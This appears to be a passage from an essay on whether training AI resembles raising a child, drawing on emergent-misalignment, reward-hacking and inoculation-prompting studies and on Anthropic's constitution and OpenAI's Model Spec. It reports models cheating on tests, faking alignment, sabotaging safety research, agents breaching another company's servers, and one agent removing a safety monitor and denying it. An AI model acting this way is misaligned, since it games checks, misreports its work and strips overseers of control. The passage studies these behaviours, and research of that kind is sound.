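This supports Bostrom on the main point, because the model's honesty came to depend more on what it thought would earn a reward as training went on. Anyone who tested it only under the second belief would have found it fairly trustworthy. But it also partly supports Ng, because the change built up during training and researchers detected it in a model that couldn't do much harm. The versions of o3 tested were not the ones OpenAI released, and there don't seem to be published results from the same method for GPT-6.2 Astra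 or Claude Fable 5.2. Such results would be better evidence of whether the low rates are reassuring than another round of ordinary tests.

So far, models have not simply outgrown cheating. Rates rose with some kinds of training and have fallen at companies that seem to have worked on the problem. Ng was right that clumsy misconduct would come first and that people would notice it. But he was too confident that there would be plenty of time, since two years after his letter, agents had broken into another company's servers while trying to pass a test.

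### Low risk because of limited ability

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued at length that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The report lists several limitations of this argument. One is that models' abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", which Ng thought wouldn't happen. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

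METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

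The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

A three-year-old's secret plan doesn't worry us because the child couldn't carry out anything dangerous. That reason no longer applies when the same person is thirty. Parents can expect a child's judgement and conscience to develop along with the ability to do harm, though not always at the same speed. In an AI model, ability and judgement depend on different parts of training, and developers are much better at increasing ability than at improving judgement.

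The limits on ability may not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

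## Raising an AI to be good

If limited ability won't keep AI systems safe for much longer, their values matter more. One old proposal is to raise an AI as good parents raise a child, with affection, good examples and some discipline. For decades people could only argue about this, because there was no AI that anyone could raise. Experiments on language models have since shown how some kinds of good and bad examples affect them.

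### The detached lever

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the proposal to raise an AI to be good rests on a mistake. His essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* (Read the Sequences) takes its name from a television show in which the heroes capture an alien spaceship that can fly through asteroids. They move a lever from its bridge to their own ship, which can then do the same, although a real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it.

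Yudkowsky thought that kindness towards a child works because evolution has given children a tendency to return it, along with many other traits they need to learn from the people around them. We notice the effects of kindness because parents differ in how kind they are, but we overlook these traits because nearly every child has them. "Try raising a fish as a Mormon", he suggested, to see how much an upbringing depends on them.

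Responding to an environment also takes more machinery than behaving the same way everywhere. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything needed to grow it, plus a way to sense cold and start the growth. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI that becomes kind if people treat it kindly would be harder to build than one that is kind regardless. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it.

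Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for the same blog, accepted that treating an AI like a human child wouldn't be enough. He asked whether they could also agree that a "grown" AI would depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky said it would, but only in the way its programmers had designed the young AI to. Hanson also thought Yudkowsky was unfair to earlier AI researchers, few of whom believed that labelling data "apple" taught a program about apples. He estimated that such mistakes had slowed the field by a factor of two at most.

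Another commenter found a weak point in the argument about complexity. A program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply every pair except 6 and 13. Flexible behaviour can therefore be simpler to build than fixed behaviour if it comes from a general ability. A good enough general learner might pick up the values of the people around it without a separate mechanism for each one. But learning what people value isn't the same as valuing it, so the objection only partly answers Yudkowsky.

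Ben Goertzel, who had proposed the virtual preschool for AI, later defended the idea of raising an AI to be good against similar criticism from the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Goertzel said that most people who wanted to teach ethics to an AI were relying on what they knew about a particular architecture and weren't mistaking the AI for a child. He thought his group's system, OpenCog, would very likely become loving and ethical if people taught it to be, though he had no proof.

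Armstrong replied that the teachers would interpret the system's answers as if they came from a person. He challenged Goertzel to say what behaviour he meant by "love" without using the word or a synonym, and to show that the teaching would produce it. Goertzel's best answer was that OpenCog stores its goals explicitly, along with estimates of how likely each action is to serve them. Researchers could inspect these while the system was young and doing simple things, then watch for unwanted changes as it matured, though he admitted that the goals and estimates would be hard to interpret in a complex system. OpenCog never became capable enough for anyone to test this, and a language model has no such list of goals to inspect.

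### Who the parents would be

Alison Gopnik compares today's language models to libraries, but she thinks parents can teach us something about more autonomous machines. The alignment problem is how to make sure that an AI's goals fit with people's. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she points out that every generation faces a version of this problem, because it has to raise intelligent, independent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them.

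Gopnik doubts that training a machine to serve people's goals would be enough, since people often have conflicting goals or don't know what they want. Someone may want to write a column and still spend the morning scrolling through bad news. Caregivers pass on what earlier generations valued, but they also protect children who are trying out goals of their own. Care also isn't an exchange of favours. A father looking after a helpless baby treats the baby's interests as part of his own.

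This describes well what parents do, but not how to get the same result from a machine. Parents start with children who already have the machinery Yudkowsky described. They also accept the risk that some children will reject their values, which is tolerable partly because those children grow up to have only ordinary human powers. The risk would be much greater with an AI more capable than the people who raised it.

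In *Raising AI* (2025), the computer scientist De Kai, who built an early translation system for the web, treats the public as AI's parents. He argues that people should stop thinking of AI mainly as a threat. In his view, AI systems copy us as children copy their parents, so we should set them a good example, for instance by engaging with a wider variety of content online.

Being copied doesn't make someone a parent, though, since children also copy their classmates. A user who clicks on different articles changes their own feed but has very little effect on how the system treats anyone else. A polite conversation with a chatbot doesn't change its weights unless the company later trains on it. The company decides what a model trains on, what earns a high score and when to release it, so if anyone has a parent's responsibility, it is the people who make those decisions.

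The work of Amanda Askell, the philosopher in charge of the character of Anthropic's model Claude, is close to raising an AI to be good. TeamDay's *Amanda Askell on Claude's Psychology and Model Welfare*, a summary of a question-and-answer session, likens her work to being asked how to raise a child after years of studying ethical theory. But when an interviewer compared Claude with a six-month-old daughter whose personality was just emerging, Askell called it "a little bit of an unusual entity" that was already better than she was at physics and programming (*A New Kind of Entity*). According to TeamDay's summary, she guides her work by asking how an ideal person would behave in Claude's situation. That question is about adult conduct and doesn't require Claude to be like a child.

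Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares AI to the mother rather than the child. At a conference in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more capable than them. He said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Since people are the babies in this comparison, the proposal isn't a claim about upbringing. It also avoids Yudkowsky's objection, because Hinton wants developers to build the machinery that makes a mother respond to crying and doesn't assume that kind treatment will produce it. He acknowledged that he didn't know how to do this.

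### What models get from human writing

Yudkowsky, writing about programs that people would code by hand, argued that an AI wouldn't come to hate its programmers for treating it badly unless they had written that response into its code. The behavior of language models has shown that this claim was too strong. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to another, although nobody had programmed it to do either. It had been trained on a vast amount of text, including text in which people threaten each other and fall in love.

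So a language model may get some of the missing machinery, or an imitation of it, from its training text. Askell takes this into account when deciding how Claude should talk to someone whose dog has died. According to Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026), she thinks Claude shouldn't pretend to have had a dog, but also shouldn't deny knowing anything about such a loss, because it was trained on so much writing about losing dogs. She would like it to say that it has no direct experience but does understand.

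However, that text was written by and about all sorts of people, and a base model can continue a cruel character's words as fluently as a kind one's. Training then has to make one sort of character much more likely than the others. Some of the best evidence about how this works comes from experiments in which researchers made the character worse.

### Bad car advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give bad advice on a single subject. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For every question they produced a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and they trained separate copies of the model on each set. Then they gave each copy 44 prompts meant to reveal bad intentions, such as a request for ideas from someone who needed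 money quickly.

The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Bad advice in the other fields had similar effects, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in general.

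*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives more recent figures. Its three models were trained on bad advice, one each on medicine, finance and sports, and then answered 168 prompts on other subjects eight times each. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that separates a network's activity into patterns that people can often interpret, and found one that was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern in the original model made the model misbehave, and suppressing it in the copies trained on bad advice made them behave better. The researchers propose that the model learns many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that training on bad advice strengthens the personas that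 would give such advice, along with their other traits.

Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a model answers as a helpful character rather than a malicious one. If the malicious character gives harmful advice half the time and the helpful one gives it 1% of the time, each harmful answer in the training data multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50. After one such answer, the odds still favour the helpful character by 20 to 1. After three, they favour the malicious one by 125 to 1. (Real training changes a model much more gradually, over thousands of examples.)

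The same reasoning explains a result from the study by Jan Betley and others that first reported the effect. They trained models on computer code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the misconduct didn't spread when the training data presented the flawed code as educational. A helpful programmer and a malicious one would both write insecure code for a class on security, so you can't tell from the example which of them wrote it.

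This is the best support so far for comparing training with upbringing. It shows that a model can draw general lessons about how to behave from specific examples, and that the reason given for an action changes the lesson. Children seem to do something similar. In 2014 Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported that children aged three to six helped more after an adult had talked to them about being "a helper" than about "helping".

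But a child who learned something false about brake fluid wouldn't start recommending bank robbery. The damage was also easy to repair. Wang and colleagues gave a model trained on insecure code about 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5%. This looks more like switching between characters the model could already produce than like reforming a bad one.

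### Permission to cheat

Reinforcement learning can reward cheating by accident. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that this could have effects similar to those of training a model on thousands of harmful answers, which no company would deliberately do to its main model. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and fake agreement with their training. When the training instructions presented reward hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the misconduct didn't spread in this way.

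Parents do much the same when they explain that bluffing is part of poker. The child learns to bluff at cards without concluding that lying is fine. Researchers call the AI version inoculation prompting. It doesn't stop the cheating, so developers still have to fix the faulty tests that reward it.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and measured misalignment as an average of ten scores. One test, for example, gave the model a chance to frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Learning to cheat raised the average. Models told in every training prompt that cheating was allowed scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. But researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from this technique in the models they tested,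 so its effect may depend on the model or the wording.

Jose and Stastny then tried teaching the lesson in advance, as a parent would. Before the programming tasks, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This seemed to work at first, as the model described reward hacking favorably and continued to do so when challenged in a debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models without this training. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across separate runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

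The researchers think pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad conduct, and that the documents were too weak to break the link and may even have strengthened it. Creating a new link was easier. When 19,000 other documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model trained on them and then taught to cheat started to reason that way about ethical questions.

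These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and companies can train on far more documents. Still, the results give us reason not to judge a model's training by asking the model about its values. A child can also recite rules without following them, but parents can usually compare what the child says with years of everyday behaviour.

### Constitutions and specifications

Anthropic tries to shape a model's values with a document it calls Claude's constitution. A user extracted an earlier version from Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned the text in training, and Anthropic published the full document in January 2026 (Willison, 2026). It describes Claude's values and character in about 20,000 words, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised training, where a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*).

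In the constitution, Anthropic generally prefers explaining its reasons and cultivating judgement to imposing rules, partly because training on a narrow behaviour can affect behaviour more broadly. For example, Claude could be trained to follow a rule that it should always recommend professional help when a conversation becomes emotional. If training enforced this rule even when it didn't help the user, Claude might learn that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. The same mechanism seems to have operated in the experiment with car advice. The constitution still includes some firm rules, such as that Claude must never claim to be human.

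OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* justifies the change on the grounds that more capable models will meet situations their instructions don't cover and will need good judgement there. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and follow the document's principles, and plans to share results later.

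The two documents differ in how much they resemble moral education. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI also cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style.

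The new Model Spec addresses the difficulty Gopnik raised about people who don't know what they want. It allows the model to point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but not to decide for itself what the user "really" wants and act on that, because this would replace the user's judgement with its own. Parents routinely make such decisions for small children, so in this respect OpenAI wants its model to treat users as adults, whatever the company's own relationship to the model.

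OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

The evidence is mixed on whether explaining values to a model makes them last. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study in which a model was trained on documents that linked a taste for certain cheeses with pro-American values. Training it on examples of one then produced the other as well, so background documents can change what a model learns from later examples. They also cite OpenAI research in which training on documents about good behaviour improved a model's conduct in situations like those in the documents. The improvement disappeared in more realistic situations, or after further training in reasoning.

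### Where upbringing stops being a guide

Like parents, developers give examples and reasons, and they have to think about what a particular lesson might teach in general. But a baby will cry when it hears another baby crying, and a toddler wants its parents' approval, before anyone has explained why other people matter. Parents can therefore teach quite carelessly and rely on the child to take the lesson roughly as they meant it. A developer who leaves a few thousand bad answers in the training data can't rely on the model to do the same.

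Developers also have options that no parent has. They can save a copy of a model, try a lesson on it, and return to the saved copy if the lesson goes badly. They can also train two identical copies with instructions that differ by one sentence, which is how we know that permission to cheat can change what a model learns from cheating. But retraining can undo good lessons as easily as bad ones, and faster than most adults would lose their conscience. If training on 6,000 wrong answers about cars can corrupt a well-behaved model, anyone who obtains its weights could do the same on purpose.

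Parents normally expect their authority to end once their children have grown up. OpenAI instead wants its models to keep supporting human oversight, including correction and shutdown, however capable they become. That is sensible while nobody can verify a model's values.

Copying also makes mistakes more serious. Different parents make different mistakes, and when a well-brought-up child turns out to be dangerous, many other adults can restrain that one person. But the copies of a model all share its faults, so even if a training method were as reliable as good parenting, a single failure could affect every copy at once, including any the company was using to monitor the others.
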